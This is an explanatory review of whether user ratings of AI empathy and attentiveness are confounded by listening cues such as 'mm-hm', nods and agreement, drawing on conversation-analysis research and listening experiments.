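# Can user ratings of an AI system's empathy and attentiveness be trusted when listening cues are not controlled?

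## What is being rated when people call an AI system empathic or attentive?

Researchers judge conversational AI systems partly by how empathic, attentive or helpful people find them. They usually rely on empathy ratings, which are scores people give for how empathic a reply or conversation partner seemed. Chatbots often score high, and in many comparisons they score higher than doctors. It is less clear what the scores measure, because people may be responding to listening cues as well as to anything the system has understood. A listening cue is any spoken, visible or written surface sign of attention or understanding, such as a nod, an "mm-hm", a restatement of what the other person said, or a phrase like "that sounds hard".

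Suppose a woman tells two voice assistants that her project will miss its deadline and that she dreads telling her manager. Both advise her to tell him today and bring a new date. One stays silent while she talks. The other says "mm-hm" twice and begins its answer with "So you're worried he'll think you hid this from him." If users rate the second assistant higher for empathy, it may have understood the problem better, users may have felt more listened to, or they may simply have rewarded the sounds and responses that people associate with a listener. The score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct. A program can also say "mm-hm" without processing a word, but it needs at least some understanding of what she said to restate it correctly.

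Voice products now differ in how often they acknowledge users who are still speaking. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*, reported that the new mode does this. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* describes a voice model that can listen and speak at the same time, which such acknowledgements require. Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *DuplexAct*, tested four commercial systems, not including GPT-Live-1, and found that they produced a short acknowledgement in only 0.2 to 3.8 percent of the cases where one was due.

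### Kinds of listening cue

"Mm-hm," a nod and a quick "yeah" are all backchannels, short signals that a listener gives while the other person keeps the turn. Linguists have studied these signals for decades under many names. Deng's *Listener response* lists well over a dozen, including Yngve's "back channels" (1970) and Schegloff's "continuers" (1982). Some listener signals are generic and fit almost any talk, such as "uh-huh." Others are specific and fit only what the speaker has just said, such as a gasp at a turn in a story.

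Cues can also be contingent, meaning they depend on what the speaker says or how she says it, or non-contingent, meaning they come on a timer or at random. In *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-duplex Models*, Züfle, Polák and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds in versions of the same recorded conversations. In one version, a model timed the backchannel using its running representation of the conversation. In another, the researchers inserted the listener's real backchannel at a random point. People who listened to the recordings found the random placement less appropriate. Contingency is still a weak sign of understanding, because a program that responds only to pauses would also produce contingent cues.

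### How researchers collect the ratings

In the simplest design, researchers pair a patient's question or a personal story with one written reply, then ask third-party raters, people who took no part in the exchange, to score the reply. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 comparisons of chatbots with health workers, all of which used third-party raters. Eight of the 15 relied on a single five-point item, typically running from "not empathetic" to "very empathetic". Only one used a validated scale, meaning one that earlier research had checked against the quality it is supposed to measure.

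These items are worded differently across studies, even though they share a label. Raters in one study scored "the empathy or bedside manner provided". In another they answered "How empathetic or friendly is the response?", and in a third they scored how well the answer "conveys understanding and care for patient concerns". A friendly reply that misses the point could score well on the second item, but it should score badly on the third if the rater notices the problem.

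Some researchers ask participants to choose between replies instead of rating them. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, showed participants a human reply and an AI reply to the same personal experience and asked which was better at addressing it. The result is a proportion, and one half means no preference. The same participants also rated each reply for compassion, partly through a reverse-scored item on how "impersonal" it was. With a forced choice, participants don't have to interpret a rating scale, but their choices don't show their reasons. Bouchard, MacFarlane and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy patients' perceptions of genetic counselor empathy responses*, offered five counsellor replies and asked which "BEST conveys the genetic counselor's understanding". About 45 percent of participants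 picked the reply containing "I'm sorry". When asked why, they gave a reason related to sympathy for only around a fifth of those choices.

Questionnaires after a live conversation come closer to ordinary use because they rely on first-person raters, who score a system they talked to themselves. One common instrument is the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its ten items. Users move a slider from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" for statements such as "The system showed interest in me", "The system understood my goals" and "I trusted the system". *A Robot That Listens* (2025) used that scale and added a more direct item on perceived attentiveness, which is how closely a speaker or observer believes the listener was listening: "How much did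 the robot seem to pay attention to what you said?"

A score for a whole conversation doesn't show how users judged each reply. In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) therefore had users go back and label every reply from "very poor" to "very good" before giving an overall judgement. They found that a single poor reply was enough to lower the overall empathy rating substantially.

### Display, understanding and feeling heard

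Any of these scores might reflect the system's display of listening, its understanding, or the user's feeling of being heard. Researchers on human empathy make similar distinctions. Bouchard and colleagues summarise a model by Barrett-Lennard that separates empathic resonance (sensing and understanding what another person feels), expressed empathy (communicating that understanding) and received empathy (the other person's perception of being understood).

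Display is what a transcript or recording contains, such as the number of backchannels, a paraphrase or a validating phrase. A researcher can count these without asking how the conversation felt. Many items that use the word "understanding" measure display. For example, when Ovsyannikova and colleagues had participants score replies for "understanding", the facet covered paraphrasing the experience, asking more about it and expressing understanding, all of which are visible in the text of a reply.

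Understanding here means that the system has taken in what the person said and uses it correctly, as shown by tests that don't rely on impressions. Riehm (2026) suggests in *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* that such a test needs a statement about the person that is definite enough to be wrong. "You are someone who needs honesty" fits nearly everyone, but a user can confirm or reject a remark that she went quiet because a comment about her brother hurt her. For voice systems, Dong and colleagues score what happens after the cue. A model that signals uncertainty while the user is talking should go on to ask a relevant question, and if it does not, the signal was well timed but did not reflect understanding.

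The user is the authority on whether she feels heard, and a third-party rater can only guess. In *Feeling heard*, Roos, Postmes and Koudenburg (2023) define the experience as the sense that one could say what one wanted and that one's words met with attention, empathy, respect and mutual understanding. Their scale for conversations between people includes the items "the other listened to what I said" and "we understood each other".

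Attentive behaviour, being understood and feeling understood do not always occur together. Speakers in *Feeling Heard*, a study of listening at work, said that attentive behaviour mattered but was typically not enough, and that they also wanted a reasonable attempt to meet their needs. *Messenger-based assessment of empathic accuracy in couples' smartphone communication* treats being understood and feeling understood as different quantities and describes the associations between them as heterogeneous, which is a looser link than one might expect. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) reports that some users gave their highest empathy rating to a coaching chatbot that the researchers had deliberately made unempathetic.

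The word "empathy" is also ambiguous. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* distinguishes cognitive empathy (recognising and understanding what someone feels), affective empathy (sharing the feeling while keeping self and other apart) and caring or motivational empathy (concern for the person's welfare and readiness to act on it). It argues that AI systems will probably do well at recognising feelings but lack affective and caring empathy, at least for now. A rater who sees only the word "empathetic" on a five-point scale has to choose which sense to rate, so two raters who give the same score may have rated different things.

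### When a cue becomes a confound

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the quality it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks and recommends that a benchmark measure only the phenomenon it is meant to test. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, so a model could lose marks for formatting on a test of something else. Listening cues could have the opposite effect, raising a system's ratings for understanding that it has not shown.

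In that case the cues are a confound, meaning that they differ between the compared systems and affect the rating but aren't what researchers want the rating to measure. If both assistants say "mm-hm" equally often, or if raters ignore it, the "mm-hm" cannot explain a gap between their ratings. The cues are also not a confound for a researcher who only wants to know which assistant displays more listening, because they are what she is studying. Whether they are also part of empathy itself is disputed. Suh and colleagues, for example, count showing interest as a dimension of empathy and list brief responses like "uh-huh" among the ways a system can show it.

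A cue can also affect ratings of qualities it has little to do with, through the halo effect, in which one favourable impression raises ratings of other qualities. Someone who warmed to the second assistant because of its "mm-hm" may also rate it higher on understanding her goals and on trustworthiness. Halo effects are hard to detect from questionnaire answers alone. Roos and colleagues designed their scale around five components, but the answers were so closely related (correlations between components ranged from .69 to .99, where 1 is perfect) that a single factor described them well. This may be because feeling heard is one thing, but a halo effect would produce the same pattern.

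### A simple model of a rating

A short equation makes the problem precise:

rating = a × understanding + b × cues + rater tendency + error

Here a is how many points a rating rises when understanding increases by one unit and the cues stay the same, and b is how many points it rises when cues increase by one unit and understanding stays the same. Rater tendency covers the rater's scoring habits, such as being generous with everything. Error is all remaining variation, from causes such as the rater's mood or accidentally moving the slider.

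Now let the same people rate two systems. Their general generosity drops out when one subtracts the scores, and on average the errors do too:

difference in ratings = a × (difference in understanding) + b × (difference in cues)

Suppose one system has an average rating of 4.2 and another 3.4, and the first is one unit higher on both understanding and cues. If a and b are the rating points added by one unit of understanding and one unit of cues, the data establish only that a + b = 0.8. The whole difference could come from understanding, or from cues, or 0.4 could come from each. Another thousand raters would make the estimate of 0.8 more precise but wouldn't show how much came from each.

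Adding more systems does not help if cues and understanding rise together across them. Suppose that each extra unit of understanding brings k extra units of cues. Substituting this into the equation gives

rating = (a + b × k) × understanding + a constant + rater tendency + error

and the researcher can estimate only the sum a + b × k. If cues and understanding move together loosely instead of in lockstep, she can in principle pull them apart, but only if she has measured both. A researcher who records understanding and leaves the cues out will still credit understanding with the extra b × k, where k is now the average rise in cues per unit of understanding.

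k may not be positive. In tests by Dong and colleagues, Raon-SpeechChat, an open model trained specifically to backchannel, did so on cue 31 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for GPT-Realtime-2.1. But when the models took their turn on time, Raon's answer properly addressed what the user wanted in 23 percent of cases, compared with 83 percent for GPT-Realtime-2.1. With two such systems, the cue term would be larger for one and the understanding term larger for the other, so they could receive equal empathy ratings despite a large gap in understanding.

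Cues that are equally frequent in every system distort ratings less, because they raise all the scores by the same amount. The ranking stays correct and only the level is wrong. Psychologists who study how well partners read each other separate these two properties as tracking accuracy and bias. *Understanding the Links Between Perceiving Gratitude and Romantic Relationship Satisfaction* illustrates them with three people who judge their partners' gratitude at 4, 5 and 6 when the partners themselves report 5, 6 and 7. The judgements track perfectly but are all one point too low. Chatbot ratings could likewise rank systems correctly by how well they understood users and still overstate how much any of them had understood.

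The equation is a simplification, most visibly because it gives each rater one fixed tendency that applies to every system. Schmidmaier and colleagues found that Chinese-speaking and English-speaking participants rated empathic system behaviour about equally, but the Chinese-speaking group rated non-empathic behaviour substantially higher. Subtracting one system's score from another's does not cancel a tendency of that kind, so the measured gap between an empathic and a non-empathic system would be smaller in the Chinese-speaking group.

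## What do "mm-hm" and other backchannels do in human conversation?

Whether an "mm-hm" should raise anyone's opinion of a listener depends on what it does in the conversation. Yngve (1970) introduced the term "back channel" in *On getting a word in edgewise* and pointed out that both people in a conversation are speaking and listening at once. He thought the back channel mattered for "monitoring the quality of communication". On this view, a listener says "uh-huh" to confirm that the message arrived, and a speaker who hears no confirmation knows to try again.

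### Passing up a turn

In *Discourse as an Interactional Achievement* (1982), Schegloff, a founder of conversation analysis, rejected the idea that tokens such as "uh huh" are evidence of attention. Conversation analysts record ordinary talk, transcribe it down to the pauses and breaths, and use what happens next to work out how the participants took each remark. Schegloff argued that a listener who says "uh huh" at best claims to be attending or understanding, and the claim can be false. Attention also doesn't explain why the listener chooses "uh huh", because almost any reply to what was just said would show attention, and in face-to-face talk the listener usually shows it already by looking at the speaker.

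Schegloff's explanation starts from how people take turns. Speakers build their talk from units such as a word, a phrase or a sentence, and listeners can tell when a unit is about to end. Someone else may start talking at the end of each unit, so anyone who wants to tell a ten-sentence story needs the others to pass up about nine chances to speak. A listener who says only "uh huh" passes up one of these chances, which shows that she thinks the story is still under way. Schegloff called tokens used like this continuers.

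A listener who says "uh huh" also passes up a chance to ask "who?" or "what?", which conversation analysts call initiating repair. She could ask after almost any piece of talk, so when she doesn't, the speaker infers that she had no trouble following. This is how "uh huh" comes to suggest understanding, although the word doesn't mean "I understand". The inference is unreliable because she may be saving her question for later or may have misheard without knowing it. Schegloff concluded that a listener who says "uh huh" shows that she takes the speaker to be midway through something, but only claims to understand what the speaker said.

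In one of his recordings, the listener misjudges even whether the speaker has finished. A man calls a radio phone-in and describes a judge who was sick of contracts that give things in large print and take them away in small print, and who declared one void. The host says "mhhm" and waits for more. The caller had apparently finished, so he has to spell out his point, that the ruling might help a woman who had called the programme a month earlier.

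### What the choice of response adds

Listeners also say things like "oh wow" while someone else is talking, and speakers treat these differently from continuers such as "uh huh". Goodwin (1986), in *Between and within*, called responses like "oh wow" assessments because the listener treats what she has just heard as, for example, remarkable, awful or funny. He compared assessments with continuers in recordings of two girls, Hyla and Nancy, talking at length. Nancy's "uh huh" often started on the last syllable of one of Hyla's clauses, and Hyla began the next clause before the "uh huh" had ended. When Nancy said "oh wow", Hyla waited for it to finish, for instance by drawing out a breath. She did this even when she had suddenly remembered something else and was about to change the subject.

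According to Goodwin, an assessment responds to the particulars of one piece of talk and may not fit the next, so speakers keep it from overlapping with what they say next. A continuer isn't tied to particulars in this way. His distinction is close to the one between specific and generic responses, and it has the advantage that speakers make it themselves, by waiting for an assessment to finish but not for a continuer.

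Generic tokens also differ from one another. *When Phonation Matters* summarises a 1984 analysis by Gail Jefferson, who found that "mm hm" and "uh huh" mark "passive recipiency", meaning that the listener is content to go on listening, while "yeah" marks "imminent speakership", meaning that she is about to talk. Rod Gardner, in the title of a 1997 paper that Deng lists, called "mm" "a weak and variable acknowledging token". An acknowledgement responds to what someone has just said, whereas a continuer invites them to say more. Schegloff observed that a listener who uses the same token four or five times in a row may be hinting at boredom, and that one who varies her tokens sounds interested. A researcher who only counted backchannels would miss this difference.

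Most earlier researchers had classed nods with "mm hm". Stivers (2008), in *Stance, Alignment, and Affiliation During Storytelling*, separated the two after studying about 40 stories that Americans told in everyday settings, with 40 nods that came without words. She distinguished aligning with a story, which means leaving the floor to the teller until she has finished, from affiliating with the teller, which means taking her side about the events. A listener who says "mm hm" only aligns, while one who nods mid-story also claims to see what the events were like for the teller and gives an early sign of siding with her. Stivers based this partly on the fact that the nods came just after tellers had given listeners a way to grasp how they felt.

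A listener can also take the teller's side too early or too weakly. When Nancy said that a play "sounds so good" before Hyla had finished describing the plot, Hyla told her to wait. At the end of a story, tellers who get only a nod tend to press for a fuller response.

### One story, line by line

In an invented example that combines these points, the woman with the late project has now spoken to her manager and is telling a friend about it.

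| Line | The woman's words | Her friend's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | So on Friday I went in to tell him about the deadline, | "Mm-hm" |
| 2 | and I hadn't slept, I felt sick, | Nods |
| 3 | and he says he told the client on Thursday that we'd finished. | "Oh no!" |
| 4 | So I had to ring them and say we hadn't. | "Mm-hm" |
| 5 | (Pause) So, yes. That was my Friday. | "Yeah, my old boss did that to me once" |

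In line 1 the friend could have started talking or asked who "him" was. She says "mm-hm" instead, so the woman carries on and assumes that her friend knows which manager she means, although the "mm-hm" doesn't show that she does.

The nod in line 2 comes just after the woman says how she felt. On Stivers's account, the friend is claiming, by nodding, to understand what that morning was like. If the friend had said "mm-hm" instead, the story would have continued just as well, but she would not have taken a side.

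An assessment like "Oh no!" in line 3 can be mistaken in a way that is easy to notice, because it fits only what the woman has just said. To choose it, the friend has to understand that telling the client was a disaster, which the woman never says. "Oh no!" would have been baffling after line 1, and if the friend had said "how lovely" in line 3, the woman would have known at once that something was wrong.

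The "mm-hm" in line 4 works less well than the one in line 1 because the story is over and the friend, much like the radio host, has treated it as unfinished. The woman pauses, gets nothing more, and has to announce the ending herself. In line 5, the friend uses "yeah" as Jefferson described, to begin a turn of her own.

A distracted friend could have produced line 1 from the rhythm of the sentence alone, and perhaps the nod in line 2, but she could hardly have produced line 3.

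### When listeners stop following the story

Bavelas, Coates and Johnson (2000) tested this in *Listeners as Co-Narrators* by distracting some listeners from the story while they stayed in the room. Their first experiment analysed 39 pairs of students who had never met. In each pair, one student told the other about a close call. Some listeners just listened, some had to be ready to summarise the story in a sentence, and some had to be ready to retell it in detail. The rest had to work out how many days were left until Christmas and then how many public holidays. Two coders who did not know the hypotheses sorted the listeners' responses in the first minute into generic and specific, and agreed on 95 percent of them.

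The three groups of listeners who followed the story responded at similar rates, about once every 3.5 seconds, including those preparing to retell every detail. Listeners who were counting days responded far less often. Raters who saw only the narrator's half of the video judged that narrators also told their stories less well to these distracted listeners. Other raters judged the plots from short summaries and found no difference between the groups, so the narrators with distracted listeners had not simply picked duller incidents.

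This design had two weaknesses. The narrators had heard the counting instruction, so they may not have bothered to tell the story well, and a listener doing sums can withdraw from the conversation altogether. Bavelas and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which listeners had to press a hidden button whenever the narrator said a word beginning with "t". These listeners looked at the narrator and listened intently to the words, but not to their meaning. Narrators in both this group and the comparison group knew only that the listener would be listening for something. This time, the researchers analysed the whole story from each of 24 pairs.

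They also scored each ending for four faults: stopping abruptly, talking on and on, speaking choppily, and needlessly insisting that it really had been a close call. The worst possible score was three, because nobody can both stop abruptly and talk on and on.

| Measure | Listener following the story | Distracted listener |
|---|---|---|
| **Counting days** | | |
| Generic responses per minute | 13.3 | 6.1 |
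| Specific responses per minute | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| Quality of storytelling (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 2.15 |
| Faults in the ending (0 to 3) | 0.69 | 1.75 |
| **Counting "t" words** | | |
| Generic responses per minute | 8.9 | about 7 |
| Specific responses per minute | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Faults in the ending (0 to 3) | 0.40 | 2.25 |

The researchers considered one narrator in the "t" condition especially skilful. He described outrunning a falling tree that clipped his foot. At the climax, his listener nodded slightly and smiled. The narrator then rambled, explained the danger again, and said, "I don't know how exciting that is".

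The figures in the table suggest that distraction mainly removes specific responses, but the statistical tests are less clear. Bavelas and colleagues found no significant interaction in either experiment, so the tests did not show that distraction affected the two kinds of response differently. They attributed the second result to a small sample and uneven variation. Another likely reason is that such a test, if run on raw rates, compares the absolute size of the drops. In the first experiment, generic responses fell by 7.2 a minute and specific ones by 3.5, so the test could easily miss that specific responses fell much further in proportion. In the second, distracted listeners kept about 80 percent of the normal generic rate but under 5 percent of the specific rate. That gap would be unlikely if both kinds depended equally on following the story.

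Bavelas and colleagues showed that distracting the listener made the narrator's story worse. The obvious explanation is that narrators missed the winces and gasps, but the researchers could not test this separately, because a responsive listener improves the story and a better story also draws more responses.

Feedback can also help the listener. Bavelas and colleagues cite a 1982 experiment in which Kraut, Lewis and Swezey had speakers summarise a film, and listeners understood it better when they could respond. This complicates the rating equation, which treats cues and understanding as separate terms. In live conversation cues may increase understanding, so removing them to study understanding alone could also reduce it.

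### How distracted listeners keep up appearances

The speaker's gaze helps a listener know when to say "mm-hm", even if the listener has lost the story. Bavelas, Coates and Johnson (2002), in *Listener Responses as a Collaborative Process*, re-examined the pairs from the second experiment whose listeners were following the story. Listeners look at speakers most of the time, while speakers glance at listeners only occasionally. Each glance starts a short period of mutual gaze, which the researchers called a gaze window.

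In the nine pairs the researchers analysed, gaze windows were open 45 percent of the time, so about 69 of the 154 listener responses would have fallen inside one by chance. Instead, 128 did, and the pattern held in every pair. The responses came late in the window, on average 69 percent of the way through, which fits the researchers' idea that the speaker looks for a response, gets one and looks away. The researchers had excluded three pairs in which the speaker looked at the listener almost never or almost always, so the pattern may not hold for everyone.

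Generic and specific responses were equally tied to the gaze windows, so a listener can use the speaker's glance to decide when to respond but not which response to give. Timing is nearly all the listener needs for an "mm-hm", while a wince also requires knowing what has just happened in the story.

Buschmeier, Malisz and colleagues, in *‘Are you sure you’re paying attention?’* (2011), looked more closely at what distracted listeners do instead. German students each listened to two holiday stories, and during one they pressed a hidden button at every word that began with "s". The researchers had annotated 14 of their 25 pairs, with 1,003 pieces of feedback. They sorted these by whether the listener signalled hearing, understanding or agreeing with the speaker, and also recorded attitudes such as surprise.

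In 11 of the 14 pairs, listeners gave less feedback when distracted, and signals of understanding dropped most consistently. Many listeners compensated, some by giving more signals of the "I hear you, go on" kind and others by expressing more agreement. Buschmeier and colleagues suggest that agreement is safer to fake than understanding, since a speaker seldom has grounds to doubt it. Their annotators sometimes struggled to tell "I hear you" from "I agree", so this division into two strategies is less certain than the overall drop. Still, a response richer than "mm-hm" isn't necessarily a sign of comprehension, because a listener can say "exactly" without having followed much.

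### Language, culture and gender

The same token can serve different purposes even within one language. In *Is “no” an acknowledgment token?*, Jefferson (2002) found that British speakers use "no" freely as a continuer, while Americans use it selectively, to side with the speaker. Mazeland, who studied Dutch, likewise suggested in *Variations in Acknowledgement Choice* that the choice between words like "yes", "no" and "mhm" depends partly on how the word relates to the utterance it answers.

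Backchannel frequency varies more visibly. Cutrone (2014), in *A cross-cultural examination of the backchannel behavior of Japanese and Americans*, reviews several studies in which Japanese speakers gave backchannels far more often than native English speakers did, whether they were speaking Japanese or English, and often while the other person was still talking. Ten Americans in a 1989 study by White took frequent backchannels as signs of comprehension, encouragement and interest, while eight Britons in Cutrone's 2005 study took them as interruptions and signs of impatience. Cutrone later recorded 30 conversations between Japanese and American students, and the Americans' negative impressions were milder than the Britons' had been, which fits that contrast. There were too few raters to call these differences national traits, but they show that an extra "mm-hm" can lower a rating as well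 as raise it.

Some Japanese participants in the 2005 study said they often gave backchannels to avoid taking the turn while still contributing, which is close to Schegloff's account of what the tokens do. There is also anecdotal evidence of Japanese speakers of English signalling understanding or agreement when they had not understood or did not agree.

In both of their story experiments, Bavelas and colleagues found no significant difference between male and female listeners in generic or specific responses. The experiments had 39 and 24 listeners, so they could have missed a modest difference.

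### Do backchannels make a listener seem attentive whatever the content?

Conversation analysts study what a response such as "mm-hm" does at the point where it occurs. Their evidence is how the speaker reacts, whether she carries on, waits, or explains herself. They seldom ask anyone for a rating, so their work has not shown that backchannels affect how people rate a listener.

They have also found that the meaning of a backchannel depends heavily on the content of the talk it responds to. Schegloff warned that analysts who collect "uh huh"s and study them apart from the surrounding talk lose sight of what the listener was doing. Another of his callers acts out how she hailed a taxi, and the host says only "mm hm". She breaks off the story to point out that she is waving her arm in her own living room, and then she gets a laugh. On its own, that "mm hm" is an ordinary continuer, but after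 her performance it looks like the host is withholding a laugh. Assessments depend even more plainly on content, and according to Stivers's evidence, nods do too.

Generic backchannels such as "mm-hm" depend least on what the speaker is saying. Listeners can time them using cues such as the end of a clause or the speaker looking up, and need to know little about the subject. Bavelas and colleagues judged the generic responses of their distracted listeners to be well timed and appropriate. They also cautioned against treating such responses as a sign of inattention, since they are the most common kind in normal listening. An "mm-hm" is therefore poor evidence of either attention or inattention.

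In *Nods, vocal continuers, and the perception of empathy in storytelling*, Voutilainen, Henttonen and colleagues asked untrained raters how empathic the listener had been in each of 317 stories from conversations between Finnish women students. They counted a vocal token such as "mm-hm" as a continuer only if it carried no emotional colouring. Following Stivers, they expected nods before the climax to raise the ratings and continuers to matter less. Instead, continuers before the climax predicted higher empathy ratings, and nods had only a weak effect.

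The ratings, rather than the transcript analysis, provide the best support for the claim from within the field, but they show only a correlation. Nobody told the listeners when to say "mm-hm", and those who said it may have been warmer in other ways that the raters noticed. The researchers recorded only whether a continuer occurred in each phase of a story, so they could not tell whether ten had more effect than one. To test whether continuers themselves affect the ratings, an experimenter has to control them, for instance by using an artificial listener that says "mm-hm" on cue without understanding the speaker.

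## Can people tell real attention from displayed attention?

Knowing how well people detect a human listener who says "mm-hm" without understanding is useful for testing a machine that does the same. *Conveying and Detecting Listening During Live Conversation* (Collins, Minson and colleagues, 2023) examined this question in five studies with 1,225 participants. To measure attention independently of the speaker's impression, the researchers either asked listeners privately whether they were listening or controlled how well they could listen. *The Listening Gap*, an article in UCLA Anderson Review, which is published by the business school where Collins teaches, describes the results of each study.

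### Speakers who believe they are being heard

In one study, 200 people talked in pairs over Zoom for 25 minutes. Every five minutes, they privately reported whether they were listening or whether they thought their partner was. People's minds wandered 24 percent of the time. Speakers judged their partners correctly about 70 percent of the time, but they would have been right 76 percent of the time if they had always answered that their partner was listening. When listeners reported that their minds had wandered, nearly 80 percent of speakers reported at the same moment that they felt heard.

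These numbers imply that speakers felt heard about 86 percent of the time when their partner was listening and about 80 percent of the time when he wasn't. When a speaker felt heard, the chance that her partner was listening was therefore about 77 percent, compared with 76 percent overall. These estimates are approximate because they combine rounded figures and rely on listeners to report their own lapses.

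In another study, 302 people talked in person for five minutes while adverts played on a screen behind the speaker. Some listeners had to pay full attention, some had to watch the adverts, and some had to watch the adverts while pretending to listen. Those who only watched the adverts expected their partners to notice, and predicted a rating of 4.78 out of 6 for attentiveness, but their partners gave them 5.18. Speakers gave the other two groups similar ratings, 5.36 and 5.42, so listeners who pretended seemed about as attentive as those who paid full attention.

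Outside observers also had trouble recognizing real attention, even though they only had to watch. Collins and colleagues showed one-minute clips to another 300 people online, after advising them to look for nods, smiles and similar cues. The observers correctly identified the listener's instructions 37 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from guessing. They judged 75 percent of the listeners who were watching adverts to be attentive, almost the same as the 76 percent for all listeners. This is a concern for research on chatbots, which relies heavily on third-party raters.

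The study closest to AI ratings separated the display of listening from hearing. More than 300 people talked over Zoom for ten minutes, and all the listeners had an incentive to come across as excellent listeners. Without telling the speaker, the researchers garbled none, 25, 50 or 75 percent of what the listener heard. Speakers rated the listener's engagement at 6.22 out of 7 when the listener heard everything and 6.00 when the listener heard a quarter. Speakers did notice something when 75 percent was garbled, because ratings on items such as "My partner made me feel heard" fell, though they did not fall at 25 or 50 percent. Even the listeners in the 75 percent group understood something, since a person who catches a quarter of the words can still pick up the topic and make a sensible remark about it.

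People also struggle to recognise their own inattention. Ninety participants listened to one story attentively and to another with music playing, and some had to follow the lyrics. They then watched silent ten-second clips of themselves and guessed which story they had been hearing. They were wrong 36 percent of the time, and they judged nearly half of the multitasking clips to be attentive. The error rate expected by chance was 50 percent, so the clips contained some information, but not much, even for people who knew their own faces and habits. Collins and colleagues conclude that speakers overestimate attention at least partly because attentive and inattentive listeners behave so similarly.

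### Overestimating understanding without any cues

Speakers overestimate how well others understand them even when the listener gives no response, so misleading cues can't be the whole explanation. Lau and colleagues (2022), in *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, seated 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers back to back. One person in each pair said twelve ambiguous phrases and tried to convey by voice alone which of four meanings she intended. "What have you been up to?", for instance, could be a friendly question or an accusation of infidelity. The listener picked a meaning, and the speaker guessed whether he had picked correctly. The researchers later played the recordings to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese and chose from the same meanings in English.

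| | Meanings the listener got right | Speaker's estimate | Listener's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener knew Chinese | 44% | 70% | 85% |
| Listener knew no Chinese | 35% | 50% | 65% |

Guessing would have produced 25 percent. The usual explanation for the speakers' error is that they know what they mean and so "hear" it in their own voices. Lau and colleagues doubt that this is the only cause, because the listeners, who did not know the intended meaning, overestimated even more.

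The speakers correctly expected the Americans to understand less, but they overestimated the gap, predicting a drop of 20 points when the actual drop was 9. Their estimates were therefore biased in level but not in how they ranked the two audiences. They were poor at judging individual phrases. The average correlation between their confidence and the listener's success was .23 for Chinese listeners and .09 for Americans, where 0 means no relationship.

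The speakers could not see the listener's face or ask a question. They might have discovered the mistake in a real conversation, so Lau and colleagues apply the result to conversation only tentatively. They also point out that feedback can hide an error. When a Y. Bassok spelled his surname over the phone, the travel agent said "OK" and sent him a ticket in the name of Y. Bass, apparently because she heard the last two letters as "OK".

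### Agreement as a second confound

Speakers also judge listening by whether the listener agrees with them. *Disagreement Gets Mistaken for Bad Listening* (Ren and Schaumberg, 2024) reports 11 studies of this effect with 3,396 adults. *Disagreement is often mistaken for bad listening* (Young, 2024) describes the first, in which students gave their views on a campus issue in a video call. The listener was an actor trained to make eye contact, nod occasionally and say things like "makes sense". Afterwards, the student read a form that the listener had supposedly filled in. Every form said that the listener had understood the student and found them thoughtful, but half the forms strongly agreed with the student's views and half strongly disagreed. Students rated the listener as more attentive when the form expressed agreement.

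The students learned of the disagreement only after the call, so a nod or "makes sense" during it could not have caused the difference in ratings. Speakers still rated disagreeing listeners lower when the researchers controlled for how likable they seemed, so general liking doesn't explain the difference either. Ren and Schaumberg propose that speakers believe their own views are correct and infer that anyone who really listened would have come to agree. In a hiring exercise, speakers also rated supervisors who agreed with them as understanding their arguments better.

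The researchers then tried to eliminate the effect by varying how well the listener listened. Schaumberg told Knowledge at Wharton, her business school's magazine, that speakers preferred a listener who agreed but was distracted by a phone over one who disagreed but listened intently and could repeat back what they had said. This is striking because repeating the content is about the best evidence of understanding that a listener can offer in conversation.

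The rating equation therefore needs another term:

rating = a × understanding + b × cues + c × agreement + rater tendency + error

Here c is the number of points that one unit of agreement adds. A researcher could give two assistants the same backchannels and still get a misleading comparison if one tells the woman with the late project that her manager is unreasonable and the other tells her she should have warned him sooner. This risk is practical because chatbots often agree with their users.

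Agreement and listening cues are separate causes of ratings, but they are hard to vary independently because cues such as "yeah" and "makes sense" can sound like agreement. In the one study that Young gives as an exception, disagreeing listeners expressed respect and interest and explained in general terms why they disagreed. Speakers thought these listeners had listened well, but also inferred that they partly agreed. An experimenter who adds validating phrases to a chatbot's replies may likewise raise its ratings through agreement while believing that she is studying listening cues. A neutral "mm-hm" is safer, although some people may hear agreement in that too.

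### How much difference one "mhm" or nod makes

In a live conversation, a louder "mhm" may come with a warmer face or a better story, so researchers have to isolate it to measure its effect. Oertel, Gustafson and Black (2016), in *Towards Building an Attentive Artificial Listener*, took backchannels from recorded group discussions and inserted two from the same person, one at a time, at the same point in the same sentence. Online raters then chose the version in which the listener sounded more attentive, and they tended to choose the louder backchannel. In 71 pairs that compared "aha" with "mhm" at the same flat, slightly falling pitch, raters preferred "aha" in 55 and "mhm" in 12.

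Oertel, Lopes and colleagues extended the method to nods in a companion paper with the same main title. They copied 77 real nods onto an avatar so that the listener's looks and facial expression stayed the same. In most of the 439 pairs, raters saw no clear difference. Where at least two thirds of raters agreed, the nod that seemed more attentive was on average about 40 percent deeper and lasted 0.8 seconds instead of 0.5. In 200 comparisons between a nod and a spoken token, raters judged the nod more attentive in 77 and the token in 13, and the rest were ties. The researchers suspect that the spoken tokens in these recordings were unusually flat, so the result may not show that nods seem more attentive in general.

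Raters in these experiments had a broad definition of an attentive listener, which included being considerate and careful to meet the speaker's needs, so some may have chosen the "mhm" that sounded kinder instead of the one that sounded more attentive. They also compared very short clips that differed in one respect, which makes a small difference easy to notice.

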